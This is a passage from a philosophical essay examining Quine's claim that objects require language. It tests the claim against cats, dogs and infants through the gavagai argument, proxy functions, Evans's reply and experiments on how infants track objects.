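"An object has been posited, a cat," he wrote. The example is the earlier one of the white cat and black dog, with more features added, and the dog in the yard has a practical reason to get it right. If it has learned that white cats scratch and tabbies do not, it should back away from a bristling white cat and stand its ground against a bristling tabby, whatever other cats are asleep nearby.

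It is less clear that the dog needs an object to hold the features together. An earlier version of the example, which Quine worked out in 1984 in *Eventos y reificación*, shows another way to do this. One can say, with some strain, that it is catting whitely, bristlingly and dogwardly. The adverbs all modify one verb, so the features go together, but the sentence has no more of a subject than "It's raining heavily".

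Quine took the idea from Davidson's work on adverbs. Davidson considered the sentence "Sebastian walked slowly and aimlessly in Bologna". If "walked slowly" and "walked slowly and aimlessly" were separate predicates that had to be learned separately, there would be no limit to the number to learn, and nobody could master the language. Davidson therefore supposed that there is such a thing as a walk, and that this walk was slow, aimless, in Bologna and Sebastian's. The adverbs become ordinary predicates of the walk. Quine did the same with an eruption that was brilliant, noisy and disastrous, and then with the cat. In each case the object links clauses that "and" leaves too loosely connected.

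Some of this argument applies to animals. A brain is finite, so an animal cannot have a separate response for every combination of features it may meet, and it must have some general means of combining them. But the argument does not show that this means has to be an object. Quine preferred "something is a cat and is white" to "it's catting whitely" because standard logic has variables and no adverbs, and scientists need a logic that lets them connect observations with theory. He added that he did not consider this logic the original or inevitable pattern of human thought. If people can think without it, we can conclude little about a dog from its failure to use it.

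The cat in this example also lasts no longer than the glimpse. Quine stressed in both versions that a momentary cat is enough, since all four features are present at once. A creature with momentary objects could still tell one from two. It could register that there is a cat here and a different one there, which takes two variables and a sign for difference:

∃x ∃y (x is a cat ∧ y is a cat ∧ x ≠ y)

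That would be half of individuation, because the creature would have no use for the question whether this cat is the same one that was here yesterday.

### A cat that lasts

For the lasting cat Quine turned to a sentence about learning, to the effect that a cat made ill by a spoiled fish will keep away from fish from then on. Suppose that Tom eats the fish and is ill, and that Flora, who has never liked fish, leaves hers the next day. A cat ate spoiled fish, a cat sickened, and a cat later avoided fish. If Tom goes straight back to the fish bowl, however, Quine's sentence is false. It needs a variable that covers the whole story:

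∀x (if x is a cat and x eats bad fish and x falls ill, then x keeps away from fish from then on)

The meal and the avoidance may be weeks apart, so the value of *x* must be a cat that persists from one to the other. Quine presented the sentence linking them as a step beyond observation sentences, because a speaker who can say it already has some theory of earlier and later. He could instead have strengthened "if … then" with a notion of necessity or possibility, but he preferred to posit the cat because he distrusted those notions more than he distrusted enduring objects.

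A cat can learn to avoid fish without grasping any of this. Tom's behaviour makes him an instance of the generality, but he doesn't have to represent the cat that was ill and the cat that now faces the bowl as one and the same. The illness changed his nervous system, and he brought the same nervous system to the next meal. His learning relies on his being the same cat, whether or not he keeps track of it.

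Suppose a third cat benefits by stealing from whichever cat has gone off fish. This onlooker, by contrast, has to connect the animal it saw being sick on Monday with one of the animals at the bowls on Friday. If Tom is ginger and Flora is grey, it can do this using features, because it only has to learn that ginger cats leave their fish. It would need something else only if the two cats looked, smelled and moved alike.

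### Two balls exactly alike

In Quine's example, a very young child, still at the feature-placing stage, cannot ask whether a ball that turns up again is the same one or another just like it. The question makes sense to adults even when nobody can answer it, and Quine thought that people fully treat bodies as objects once it makes sense to them.

He chose indistinguishable balls to rule out an easier explanation. A dog may recognise its owner by a distinctive smell, but two balls that match in every way have no such feature to tell them apart. An observation sentence that fits an occasion when one ball is present would fit equally well if the other were there instead. Observation categoricals are built from observation sentences, so they can't distinguish the balls either. If a creature does distinguish "this ball again" from "another ball", it must be using something that the present occasion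 does not contain.

It can use the history of the balls, which nobody has watched in full. Quine illustrated this with a penny. To decide whether the penny in his pocket was the one that had been there a week earlier, he would have to reconstruct where he had been, which clothes he had worn and what he had spent, and settle on the simplest account that fitted. Looking harder at the penny would not help. This is what he meant by "substantial reification is theoretical". The judgement rests on a general picture of how things persist and move when nobody is looking, and cannot be checked on the spot as "It's raining" can.

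The argument is strong against anyone who infers concepts of objects from an animal's ability to sort things, but its notion of an occasion is a weak point. Quine knew that infants expect a steadily moving object to come out from behind a screen. He replied that this happens within the "specious present", the short time a person experiences as now, and that the infant only expects a present feature to continue. He did not say how long the specious present lasts. If it lasts a second or two, a cat that waits ten minutes at the hole where a mouse vanished has exceeded it. If it can cover any delay an animal can manage, no success could count against the reply. The argument needs a limit that does not depend on the result.

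It is also unclear whether the general picture has to consist of sentences. Quine took a theory to be a body of sentences, so for him anything theoretical required language. But the two balls show only that the creature must go beyond present features. An animal could do that by remembering where a ball had gone and having some sense of how far a ball can travel in a given time.

### The dog that wants its own ball

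Quine allowed that some other animals may equate and distinguish bodies in this indirect way "to some extent". His example was a dog looking for a ball that disappeared fairly recently in one direction. The dog might not settle for a similar ball that turns up at an unlikely distance. Quine's main point remained that recognising bodies across time is beyond the reach of observation sentences and categoricals.

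The concession is large if taken at face value. The dog would be doing a small version of what Quine does with the penny. Given two balls that match in every feature, it treats one as the wrong ball because of where it is and how long ago the other disappeared. If dogs can do that, a creature without pronouns can tell the same thing again from another just like it. The claim that there are no objects without language would then be false, at least for anyone who takes that distinction to be decisive, as Quine appears to when he discusses the balls. He could still maintain that the dog's achievement is slight. It may last only minutes and extend only to balls, and it is certainly nothing like the scheme of things that lets a person wonder about last week's penny. But language would then extend an ability that animals already have rather than create it.

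On a more modest reading of the example, the dog may simply have learned to expect ball in that part of the garden. A ball somewhere else does not meet this expectation, just as rain over the next valley does not meet an expectation of rain here. On this reading, the dog refuses the distant ball because it is in the wrong place, and does not need to identify which ball it is. Feature-placing is enough to explain the refusal, and the observer can add "Ball-over-there" to the list of sentences.

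The two readings predict different behavior when place and identity are separated. If the dog sees its ball roll away from where it was looking, and an identical ball is then left there, a dog that expects ball there should be satisfied, while a dog that wants its own ball should go after the one that rolled away. Experimenters have since run similar tests, hiding and swapping objects in front of dogs, apes and infants. Quine uses "perhaps" twice in his own sentence and cites no data, so the sentence is best read as an admission that the matter is open to experiment. A strict version of his view would not allow even that, because if having objects simply *were* having pronouns, we could not learn whether dogs have objects by experimenting on them.

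### Why Quine settled on pronouns

Persistence cannot be the mark of every object, because people also speak of numbers and classes, and it makes no sense to ask whether a number has returned after an absence. Quine therefore looked for a mark that would cover both cats and numbers. He chose pronouns, which he called the most decisive general mark of reification in English and related languages. The "it" in the sentence about the willow was an early case. Relative pronouns such as "which" and "that" take reification further, and in logical notation variables handle all of it.

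Quine cared about the function of pronouns, which is to refer to the same thing from clause to clause while the speaker says more about it. He did not think variables themselves were essential. Predicate-functor logic has no variables, and in it the objects people accept are whatever their one-place predicates are true of.

Cats have no pronouns, but some of what pronouns do seems possible without them. Suppose a cat watches a lump move under a rug, then hears a squeak from it, and finally sees a tail come out at the edge. The three clues arrive at different times and places. If the cat now treats the lump as a mouse, it has attributed all three to one thing. To capture this in an occasion sentence, an observer would have to describe a squeak and a tail that lie along a single path, and would need a new description for every path the lump might take. Quine could answer that everything happened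 in one continuous episode, so only a momentary object, or one that lasts slightly longer, is involved. That reply is fair for this example, but it would be weaker if the lump sat still for an hour while the cat was away.

### The earlier account in *The Roots of Reference*

In older work Quine had tied objects to language more tightly. In the preface to *The Roots of Reference*, a book about how children come to refer to things, Quine (1973) listed words a child must master before it is beyond doubt speaking of objects. They include "same", "another", "that" and "it", along with the plural ending, and he held that none of them is available at the level of observation sentences. The child learns them together, each with the help of the others, which Quine compared, as he had in *Word and Object*, to climbing a chimney by pressing against both sides at once.

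In *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world*, Susan Carey (1994) explains Quine's view that a baby who does not yet have the idea of an object responds to "bottlehood". The baby can learn that bottlehood goes with milk, or with the word "bottle". What adults would count as three bottles is also bottlehood to the baby, and nothing in how it sees the world separates them into three. Once the child has the idea of an object, it reinterprets words it learned earlier, so that "Mama" becomes the name of one lasting person.

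*Quine on Reference and Quantification*, by the philosopher Michael Glanzberg, sets out the order of these steps more clearly. General terms come first. To use "apple" properly, a child has to learn what makes something one apple, which it did not need to know to announce the presence of apple. Relative clauses come next. Starting from "I bought Fido from a man that found him", the child learns to say that Fido is a thing *x* such that I bought *x* from a man that found *x*. This gives the child a variable, and words such as "every" and "some" complete the apparatus.

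*Pursuit of Truth* places the first sign of objects at a much lower level, in the mere coincidence of blue and pebble. This was a late change. Nunez reports that in the Stanford lectures of 1980 Quine still placed predication, and even standing sentences such as "Dogs are animals", in the stage before reference to objects. The change may have been more in emphasis than in view, since he never held that coincidence was enough. Gibson quotes a 1992 passage in which Quine describes the reification of bodies as coming in stages, each affirming existence more emphatically than the one before, with recognition after long absences as the last.

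The later account is more useful for studying animals because it lets an experimenter ask how far a cat gets towards having concepts of objects. On the earlier account, the cat has not started and there is nothing more to say about it, because no behaviour counts as having half of the word "another". But the earlier account does single out "same" and "another", the words that matter for the two balls.

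Quine's account also has difficulty explaining how the child learns these words. In the book, the child learns "same dog" from pairs of pointings, as when an adult points to a dog's head and then to its tail. The lesson works only if the child takes both gestures to be directed at one dog. A child who saw only dog here and dog there would get the same impression from gestures at two dogs standing close together. So it seems that the child must already have some grasp of what one dog is before learning the words, and a cat might have whatever provides that grasp. Quine did allow that people and other animals alike are disposed to notice bodies, but he treated this as a matter of what strikes them as similar, and his critics have doubted that similarity is enough.

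### A household in which everyone has a name

People can sometimes do without variables, which matters if variables are the mark of objects. In a household of five, "Someone is asleep" can be replaced with "Ann, Bob, Carl, Dora or Ed is asleep". Gibson quotes Quine as saying that once a universe is finite and its size is specified, "ontological considerations lose all force".

This has odd results as a claim about what people take to exist. A shepherd who has named each of his twelve goats, and who speaks only of them, would have no goats in his ontology. Once a kid is born and not yet named, "Some goat is missing" no longer amounts to a list of named cases, and his ontology includes all thirteen animals, even though his dealings with the original twelve have not changed.

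There is a logical difficulty as well. "Someone is asleep" is equivalent to the list only if the list is complete, and to state that it is complete a speaker has to say that everyone is either Ann or Bob or one of the others. This takes a quantifier:

∀x (x = Ann or x = Bob or x = Carl or x = Dora or x = Ed)

A speaker who had really given up quantifiers could not say that there are five people and no more. The person who makes the reduction knows this, and is still using the apparatus that the speaker supposedly does not need. Quine could reasonably reply that he was comparing notations and never meant to describe a mind, but that makes the criterion less relevant to cats.

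A cat that lives with these five people, two of whom are identical twins who use the same soap, might be able to tell the twins apart only by keeping track of which of them went upstairs. It would then be doing what the case of the two balls calls for, in a finite world where everyone has a name. Yet by the criterion of variables there would be no objects in its world. The criterion therefore tests for the ability to generalise about things one cannot name, while the case of the two balls tests for a different ability, that of following a particular thing through time. An animal might be able to follow a thing in this way without being able to generalise about things it cannot name. Adult speakers can do both, which may be why Quine could treat the two abilities as parts of a single development.

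The point about names helps show where evidence might lie. A cat may respond in a special way to each person in the house, but an observer can always attribute this to a voice or a smell. The cat has no special response to each mouse. If it still treated two mice that were exactly alike as different mice, the features it responds to could not explain why.

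## Whether behaviour can settle which objects are meant

Suppose that a cat treats two exactly similar mice as two, and that when one of them runs behind the stove, the cat keeps looking for that one. Quine thought that concluding from this that the cat takes there to be mice would go further than the evidence. Whenever a mouse is present, so are its front half, an attached ear, and the brief stage of its life that is passing at that moment. The cat's behaviour therefore might not show whether it is concerned with the mouse or with one of these.

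### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

A linguist who hears "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past can match it with the English sentence "Rabbit" by noting when speakers assent to it. In *Word and Object*, Quine argued that this match does not settle what "gavagai" refers to if it is a term. It could be true of rabbits, of undetached parts of rabbits, or of short stages of rabbits. It could also name the single scattered object that all rabbits make up together, or the rabbithood that appears wherever there is a rabbit. Speakers would assent to "Gavagai" on the same occasions in every case.

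Pointing does not narrow the choice, because a finger that points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could point first to the ears and then to the tail and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the speaker says yes, whole rabbits look like the better guess, because the ears and the tail are different parts. But the linguist can ask this only after translating the native word for "same", and there is more than one way to do so. Suppose that the word is "plek". Two manuals of translation fit the speaker's answer:

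| | "gavagai" | "plek" | What the speaker agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual A | rabbit | is the same as | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit |
| Manual B | undetached rabbit part | is part of the same rabbit as | This rabbit part is part of the same rabbit as that one |

A manual that translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" works too, if it translates "plek" as "is a stage of the same rabbit as". Quine claimed that a linguist can always make up for an odd translation of "gavagai" with an odd translation of the words for "same" and related terms, and still fit the occasions on which speakers assent to whole sentences.

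Quine expected the objection that judgements of identity are easy to spot, even in "a speechless animal". He agreed that conditioning reveals judgements of resemblance. But a cat that responds the same way to two mice shows only that they are alike to it, whereas the linguist was asking whether something is one and the same.

An experimenter could try to settle that question by training a cat to signal when a mouse is the same one as before. Suppose the cat learns to press one pedal when a mouse that hid comes out again, and another when it has watched that mouse leave the room and a double comes out instead. One psychologist translates a press of the first pedal as "same mouse", and a colleague translates it as "stage of the same mouse as before". Both translations fit every press the cat makes, so no further training can show which is right.

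Both psychologists, however, would be wrong about a cat that never learned the task. Each description implies that the cat connects what it sees now with one particular thing it saw earlier, and its behaviour could be evidence against that. This is harder to test in an animal without words for "same" and "another". But the choice between mice and mouse stages stays open even for a fluent human speaker, so the animal's lack of words is not the reason it stays open.

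### Exchanging every object for another

Rabbit parts and stages are where the rabbit is, but in *Pursuit of Truth* Quine gave a more abstract argument in which the substitutes can be anywhere. It uses a proxy function, a rule *f* that assigns one proxy to each object a theory is about, with no two objects sharing a proxy. Every predicate is then reinterpreted so that if it used to be true of *x*, it is now true of *f*(*x*) instead.

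A world with three objects is enough to show how this works. Tom is a cat, Pip is a mouse, and there is a stove. Tom chases Pip, and Pip is behind the stove. Let the proxies be:

*f*(Tom) = Pip, *f*(Pip) = the stove, *f*(the stove) = Tom

| Expression | Usual reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Pip |
| "Pip" | Pip | the stove |
| "the stove" | the stove | Tom |
| "is a mouse" | true of Pip | true of the stove |
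| "chases" | true of Tom and Pip, in that order | true of Pip and the stove, in that order |
| "is behind" | true of Pip and the stove, in that order | true of the stove and Tom, in that order |

"Tom chases Pip" is now about Pip and the stove, and it is still true, because "chases" is now true of that pair. "Tom is a mouse" was false and remains false, since "Tom" now names Pip and "is a mouse" is true only of the stove. Quantifiers make no difference. Consider this sentence:

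∃x (x is a mouse ∧ x is behind the stove)

The sentence used to be true because of Pip, and now it is true because of the stove. We can't detect the exchange by counting either. *f* never gives two objects the same proxy, so "is a mouse" is still true of exactly one thing. For the same reason, we don't have to reinterpret the word "same" when we use a proxy function, though we do with the translation manuals that use rabbit parts and stages.

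Quine's example reinterprets "Tabitha", a cat's name, as a name for the entire cosmos minus the cat, and treats all other terms for bodies in the same way. People who adopted this reading would still utter the same sentences on the same occasions. They learned "Mouse" as a whole sentence connected with certain stimulations, and that connection does not depend on what the word denotes. Quine thought the reinterpretation would be gratuitous and wanted only to show that it was possible. He concluded that structure is what matters to a theory, and that any objects that fit the structure will do. He also cited a theorem of logic that lets one reinterpret a suitably tidied theory as being about only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

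The argument also applies to the cat that pounces on a lump under a rug after the lump has moved, squeaked and shown a tail. A psychologist might explain the pounce by saying that the cat has attributed all three clues to one thing, *x*. The explanation works because the clues share an *x*, and it would work equally well if *x* were everything in the universe except the mouse, provided that the psychologist also reinterpreted "moves", "squeaks" and "has a tail".

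The cat pounces on the mouse and not on the rest of the universe, but that alone does not settle what to assign to *x* when describing the cat's state. To exclude the rest of the universe, we need a principle that connects the state with its object. Many philosophers accept that a word or a mental state is about something partly because that thing causes it. This principle rules out the cosmos minus the mouse, but it does not by itself rule out parts of the mouse, such as its ears. Williams (2007) points out in *Gavagai again* that causal principles do not help against rabbit parts and stages, since these typically help to cause whatever the rabbit causes.

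The argument also requires objects to exchange. Every expression in the table above is either a name or a predicate with places for objects. Sentences taken whole, such as "Rain" and "Mouse", have no such places, so there is nothing to exchange. Proxy functions therefore cannot show whether a cat takes the world to contain objects. They apply only if it does, in which case they show that its behaviour does not settle which objects these are.

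### From no language to no ontology

Quine concluded that a term refers to something only relative to a way of translating it. A linguist who reports that "gavagai" denotes rabbits has chosen a translation manual that uses "rabbit" over others that fit the speakers' behaviour equally well. Speakers can avoid this choice in their own language by taking its words at face value, so that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, "whatever they are".

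This suggests an argument that animals have no ontology at all:

1. A creature refers to particular objects only relative to a translation into some background language, or by way of a language that it takes at face value itself.
2. A cat has no terms for anyone to translate, and no language to take at face value.
3. So a cat does not refer to any particular objects, and it has no ontology.

The conclusion goes too far. If the premises are true, nothing determines whether the cat is concerned with mice or with mouse stages, but it could still be concerned with objects. Similarly, the number we give for today's temperature depends on our choice of scale, but days were warm or cold before anyone devised a scale.

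It is also unclear why taking a language at face value should settle which objects are meant if an animal's use of its own perceptual states does not. Speakers mostly use their words without reflection, much as a cat uses its eyes. Quine could reply that speakers can also say that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, which requires a language for talking about words. But this is only a reason to think that cats cannot *state* what they refer to.

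Grabarczyk rejects as speculation the attempt to credit animals with an ontology by locating the background language inside their heads, in a code with its own variables and quantifiers. He says the idea of a language of thought is controversial even for human beings, who at least provide speech to analyse.

The argument would succeed if we added the premise that having an ontology is the same thing as having pronouns and quantifiers. But the relativity of reference does not support that premise, and anyone who accepts the premise can reach the conclusion without appealing to the relativity of reference.

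### The rule of ontological parsimony

Grabarczyk aims at a weaker conclusion. He defends what he calls the rule of ontological parsimony, which tells anyone who does not credit a creature with a highly sophisticated language to make no assumptions about its ontology. He argues for it from three premises:

1. Every description of an observation has a paraphrase that uses different categories, such as sets of parts instead of individual things.
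2. The only way to find out which of these descriptions an observer employs is to ask the observer.
3. Nobody has taught an animal a language sophisticated enough to ask it in.

If these claims are true, the rule follows. Researchers still need some words to describe what an animal does, and Grabarczyk accepts "the dog sees an object" as a manner of speaking, but he objects when researchers treat it as a finding about the dog.

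To support the first two premises, Grabarczyk prints a row of dashes and asks whether the reader sees a dotted line or a set of hyphens. He cannot see how observation could settle the question. He also sees no point in asking whether a shepherd dog guards sheep or a flock. In another example, a dog chases a ball until it rolls under a bed, then runs round to wait for it on the other side. The dog seems to understand that the ball follows a path, but it may take the bed for a natural phenomenon that destroys balls and creates exact copies of them. In case this theory seems too complicated for a dog, Grabarczyk asks whether a theory of objects moving through three-dimensional space is any simpler.

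He thinks breaking the rule has led to exaggerated claims. Researchers have credited parrots and bees with the ability to abstract because the animals respond to a property that many different things share. This is impressive if the animals begin with objects and have to separate the property from them, but there is no abstraction to explain if they perceive properties from the start.

The example of the bed does not support the rule very well. A dog with that strange theory still thinks there are balls, and more of them than there really are. The example leaves open whether the dog regards the ball that comes out as the one that went in, and its behaviour could be evidence about that. A dog that cared about its own ball would have no reason to prefer a copy to any similar ball lying nearby. If we add that the dog treats a copy exactly as it would treat the original, then "copy of its ball"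 applies in just the cases where other people say "its ball", and we are back at the choice between two manuals.

The second premise is the most doubtful. If Quine is right, asking does not settle which objects are meant even among human beings, because the linguist must first translate "same". The rule would then forbid us to assume anything about the ontology of foreigners. If asking does work, presumably it works because people's answers fit best into one overall account of what they say and do. Animals' behaviour could also support such an account without any answers, though probably less firmly.

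The first premise is plausible for one observation at a time, but it is harder to find a paraphrase that works for everything a creature does with combinations of features.

### Evans on white rabbits

The British philosopher Gareth Evans based his reply to Quine on such combinations in "Identity and Predication" (1975). According to Williams, Evans held that a general term should apply to objects whose boundaries in space and time matter to the speakers who use it. Evans seems to have derived this from a more basic demand that a theory of what people's words mean should be simple.

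Suppose that "rabbit" is true of all undetached rabbit parts. We then have to decide what "white" is true of, so that "white rabbit" comes out right. Evans considered three answers and found a problem with each:

- If "white" is true of white things only, then a brown rabbit with a white foot makes "white rabbit" true, because the foot is white and is an undetached rabbit part.
- If "white" is true of the parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" works but "white house" does not.
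- If "white" is true of the parts of any white thing, "white house" works as well. But the white foot is itself a white thing, so its toes count as white, and the brown rabbit makes "white rabbit" true again.

None of this happens if "rabbit" is true of whole rabbits. People do not call a rabbit white because one foot is white, so their use of "white rabbit" depends on how the colour is distributed over the whole animal, out to its edges.

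Although Evans was writing about speakers, much of his point applies to animals. A cat that has learned that white mice bite might avoid them but still stalk brown mice, including one with a white foot. An observer who thinks the cat is concerned with mouse parts has to explain why the white foot does not deter it. It would be simpler to say that the cat is concerned with whole mice.

Williams offers an answer on Quine's behalf, in which two rabbit parts are counterparts if they belong to the same rabbit. "White" is true of a part if that part and all its counterparts make up something with a white outer surface. The white foot of a brown rabbit is not "white" in this sense, because it and its counterparts make up a brown rabbit. In a context where people are talking about feet rather than rabbits, two parts are counterparts only if they belong to the same foot, so the foot can count as white.

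Rabbit stages can be handled similarly. A hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday contains infinitely many momentary rabbit stages, but if people count two stages as one whenever they are stages of the same rabbit, the count is one.

Rabbit parts have a further problem, which Williams takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Any bit of a rabbit's ear is part of a rabbit and part of an ear. If "rabbit" and "ear" are true of such parts, the sentence "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true, but no ordinary speaker of English would assent to it. Williams tries letting "rabbit" depend on context, as "white" does, so that the sentence is false unless the context changes halfway through. However, he finds no good reason why the context should not change, and he regards this as a serious problem for rabbit parts. The problem does not affect rabbit stages in the same way. Evans conceded that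 he had shown only that some plausible schemes for saving Quine's view failed, and had not ruled out every such scheme.

Even where Williams's scheme succeeds, it relies on the relation of belonging to the same rabbit. Anyone who used it to describe a cat would have to say that the cat's behaviour depends on which parts belong to one mouse. They would then concede a good deal to Evans, since on either description the cat must be sensitive to the boundaries of whole mice.

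Quine could answer that sensitivity to a boundary does not amount to reference, and that a preference for simple translations belongs to the translator. He expected linguists to impose their own ontology on the people they study unless another choice made things strikingly simpler, and he thought this entirely proper. Yet when he imagined deciding whether a penny in his pocket was last week's penny, he accepted the simplest plausible account. He would need to explain why simplicity is a guide to the truth about pennies but only a convenience when a psychologist says that a cat is after mice. His explanation was that rival translations can fit all possible behaviour. Whether this is enough depends on whether one thinks that facts about reference must show up in behaviour, and Evans's reply does not settle that.

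### Reporting what a cat perceives

People readily say that a cat perceives that it is raining. Quine explained such reports by describing how a woman called Martha teaches someone the sentence "It's raining". She should encourage him to say it only when he notices rain, so she has to be able to tell when he does. She watches his face and what is in front of him, and imagines what she would say in his position. In effect, she is already using the sentence "He perceives that it's raining".

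This sentence reports an event in the learner's nervous system by its outward signs. Two such events may differ greatly, even in one person, because there are many signs of rain. Quine thought it hopeless to describe in neurological terms what all perceptions of rain have in common. Martha does not need such a description, and neither does someone who sees a cat flatten its ears and run for the porch.

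The same method extends to sentences that are less closely tied to observation. For example, someone who paces the platform and keeps looking at the clock perceives that the train is late. Quine noted that the further such reports move from observation, the more they depend on the reporter's background knowledge and guesswork. "The cat perceives that it is raining" is therefore better supported than "The cat perceives that dinner is late".

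Reports that name a thing, such as "The cat sees the mouse", seem to avoid that-clauses. Quine considered what makes it true that someone sees a bowl. The light comes from a lamp as well as from the bowl, but the eyes are focused at the bowl's distance. This rules out the lamp, but not a patch of the bowl's surface, its nearer half, or the bowl together with some of its surroundings. Quine held that the perceiver's own observation sentence, if he volunteered one, would decide between these. Cats volunteer none, so the reporter has to decide, and she says "the mouse" because "Mouse" is what she would say in the cat's place.

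Reports of belief are also in the reporter's words, and Quine, unlike Davidson, allowed them for creatures without language. He treated the that-clause as a quotation, in which the words need not refer to anything as they do when the reporter speaks for herself. Two sentences that look much alike are therefore very different:

- The cat believes "∃x (x is a mouse ∧ x is in there)".
- ∃x (x is a mouse ∧ the cat believes that x is in there).

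In the first sentence, the quantifier is inside the quotation, so the sentence does not imply that the cat has an ontology. In the second, the quantifier is outside the quotation and ranges over the things in the reporter's world, so the sentence relates the cat's belief to an actual mouse. Quine knew of no adequate guidelines for the second kind of sentence. With a person, one would have to ask questions and gather beliefs of the first kind, which is impossible with a cat.

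Grabarczyk makes a similar point with the sentence "The dog sees my client", which can be true even if the dog knows nothing of its owner's business. He thinks that we should understand "The dog sees an object" in the same way. But the two cases are not quite alike, because some of the dog's behaviour might well depend on whether there is one man or two, whereas none of it is likely to depend on whether the man is a client.

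### A matter of fact or of translation

On Quine's view, reports of what animals perceive are partly factual. Each perception is an event in a particular brain, and a complete neurology could describe it. But "perceptions that there is a mouse" would not be a neurological category. People group the events this way by fitting a cat's situation to a sentence of their own. Quine wrote that a translator is "bound to impose about as much as he discovers", and someone who describes a cat has at least as much freedom to impose.

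This does not make mice any less real. Hubálek (2025) explains in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* that Quine firmly believed in sticks and stones but thought it hopeless to ask what objects there are independently of any theory.

If Quine is right, whether the cat is concerned with mice, mouse stages or the rest of the cosmos is a matter of translation. The same is true of people, so this cannot distinguish their ontology from a cat's. But behaviour can show whether the cat treats one thing as two, or a returning thing as a new one. Suppose the cat and two observers see two identical mice go behind a stove and one come out. One observer expects the cat to keep watching for the other mouse, and her colleague expects it to lose interest. They disagree about the cat, and they can find out who is right by waiting. But if the cat keeps watching, and they then disagree over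 whether it is waiting for a mouse or for a further series of mouse stages, waiting longer will not help them.

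## Experiments on whether animals and infants keep track of objects

Psychologists have shown infants, apes and other animals scenes much like the one with two mice and a stove, using toys or grapes instead of mice.

Quine explained such results by saying either that the expectation does not reach beyond the momentary present or that the animal is responding to a distinctive trait such as an odour. An experiment is strong evidence against him only if neither explanation fits, and many of the best-known experiments do not meet that standard.

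### Teaching two-year-olds a new word

Quine's claim about children is easier to test than any claim about cats, because he tied the idea of separate things to words such as "a", "another" and "same". English-speaking children begin to use these words with the right nouns at around two and a half. If Quine is right, younger children should not yet distinguish countable things, such as cups, from stuff, such as sand.

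Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, taught invented words to 24 children who were just over two on average. On object trials, an experimenter might show a child a T-shaped metal plumbing joint and call it "my blicket". She then set out a plastic joint of the same shape and a few chunks of the metal, and asked which was the blicket. On substance trials, the new word, perhaps "stad", named something like hair gel or hand cream, and the child chose between a different substance in the same arrangement and the same substance in a different arrangement. The children nearly always chose the whole joint on the object trials, and mostly chose the same substance on the substance trials.

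Half of the children heard phrases such as "a blicket" and "some stad", whose grammar showed whether the new word named an object or a substance, but these children did no better than the rest. How well the children distinguished count nouns from mass nouns in their own speech was also almost unrelated to how well they distinguished objects from substances, with a correlation of only 0.06.

Plumbing joints have more striking shapes than blobs of cream, so the researchers repeated the experiment with plain objects, such as pyramids, and with substances in elaborate patterns. Two-year-olds still chose by shape and number on 89 percent of object trials and only 32 percent of substance trials. A simple preference for whole objects does not explain this difference either, since other children, free to choose something to play with, took the whole object 65 percent of the time.

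Children therefore treat solid things and stuff differently before they have the grammar. But they might just be following a rule, such as "go by shape if it's solid and by texture if it isn't". "Blicket" would then work like "spaghetti". People tell spaghetti from macaroni by the shape of the pieces, yet neither word is used to count the pieces. Carey uses this comparison to defend Quine against two reviewers who thought that nobody could notice shapes without a concept of the things that have them.

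Carey bases her case against Quine on children's grasp of number. In an earlier experiment, Soja had replaced the chunks of metal with a single whole object of the same material but a different shape. Children of two and a half chose by shape 73 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent when the alternative was a few chunks. If they had relied on shape alone, the change should have made no difference. Carey argues that they were unsure what makes something a blicket but knew that three pieces could not be *a* blicket.

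A defender of Quine could say that loose chunks look less like a plumbing joint than another whole object does. That is possible, but the children ignored the number of pieces when the word was for a cream. Under a rule based on looks, scattering would have to matter for solid things but not for stuff, and such a rule is very close to the idea of a single thing.

Children may also understand "a" before they say it. Soja tested this by using the wrong grammar, calling an object "some blicket" and a cream "a stad." Only the two-year-olds who already distinguished count and mass nouns in their own speech changed their answers. The others apparently sorted objects from stuff without help from this part of grammar. Still, they had been hearing English for two years, a problem that experiments with infants avoid.

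### Identical toys and an empty gap

Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so experimenters can show them a scene with two possible endings and time how long they look at each. Elizabeth Spelke and Roberta Kestenbaum used this method in 1986 with four-month-olds. Xu and Carey adapted Spelke and Kestenbaum's design for ten-month-olds in *Infants' Metaphysics* (1996).

The infant faced two screens with a gap between them. A white foam ball came out at the far left and went back behind the left screen. About two seconds later, an identical ball came out at the far right and went back behind the right screen. One ball could have crossed the gap in that time, but the infant saw nothing cross it. After several repetitions, the experimenter turned the screens aside and revealed either one ball or two. Other trials used two identical toy ducks instead of the balls. A second group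 of infants saw a single toy travel back and forth across the gap.

The twelve infants who saw the empty gap looked at a single toy for 9.3 seconds on average and at two for 7.5. In introductory trials, where the screens hid cups and nothing moved, they had looked for 3.8 and 4.7 seconds respectively. The infants who saw a toy cross the gap looked longer at two toys, though perhaps only because two were new to them after they had seen one so often. The groups and differences were small, but the results agree with what Spelke and Kestenbaum found in younger infants.

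Quine's appeal to a distinctive trait doesn't work here, because the balls were alike. His appeal to the momentary present is harder to dismiss, since the pause lasted only about two seconds. But he supposed that the infant expects a feature it has just perceived to continue, and these infants never saw two balls together during the event, so they had perceived no such feature. They seem to have inferred that there were two balls from the lack of any path between the places where a ball appeared.

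In Quine's terms, the infant might register "ball behind the left screen" and "ball behind the right screen" and expect both to last. But the infant would have to assume that the ball on the left stays there until it sees something leave, and that a ball on the right with no path from the left is a second ball. An infant that assumes this already distinguishes the same ball from another just like it, at least for a few seconds.

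Karen Wynn's experiments on addition support the same conclusion. Five-month-olds watched a screen hide one object on a stage, then saw a hand carry a second object behind the screen and come back empty. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one object than when it revealed two. In another version they looked longer at three than at two, so they were not just expecting more than one.

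Sensitivity to number by itself is much weaker evidence. Feigenson and Carey (2003) list experiments in which infants bored with sets of two look longer at sets of three. Infants do this with objects, but also with jumps and syllables, which are not bodies. An observer could record this sensitivity as an occasion sentence, like the cat's "Mouse-pair".

### A duck and a ball

If infants keep track of things by their distinctive traits, they should do so most easily when the things look very different. Xu and Carey tested this with one wide screen. A yellow duck came out on the left and went back, and then a white ball did the same on the right. Adults conclude there are at least two toys behind the screen.

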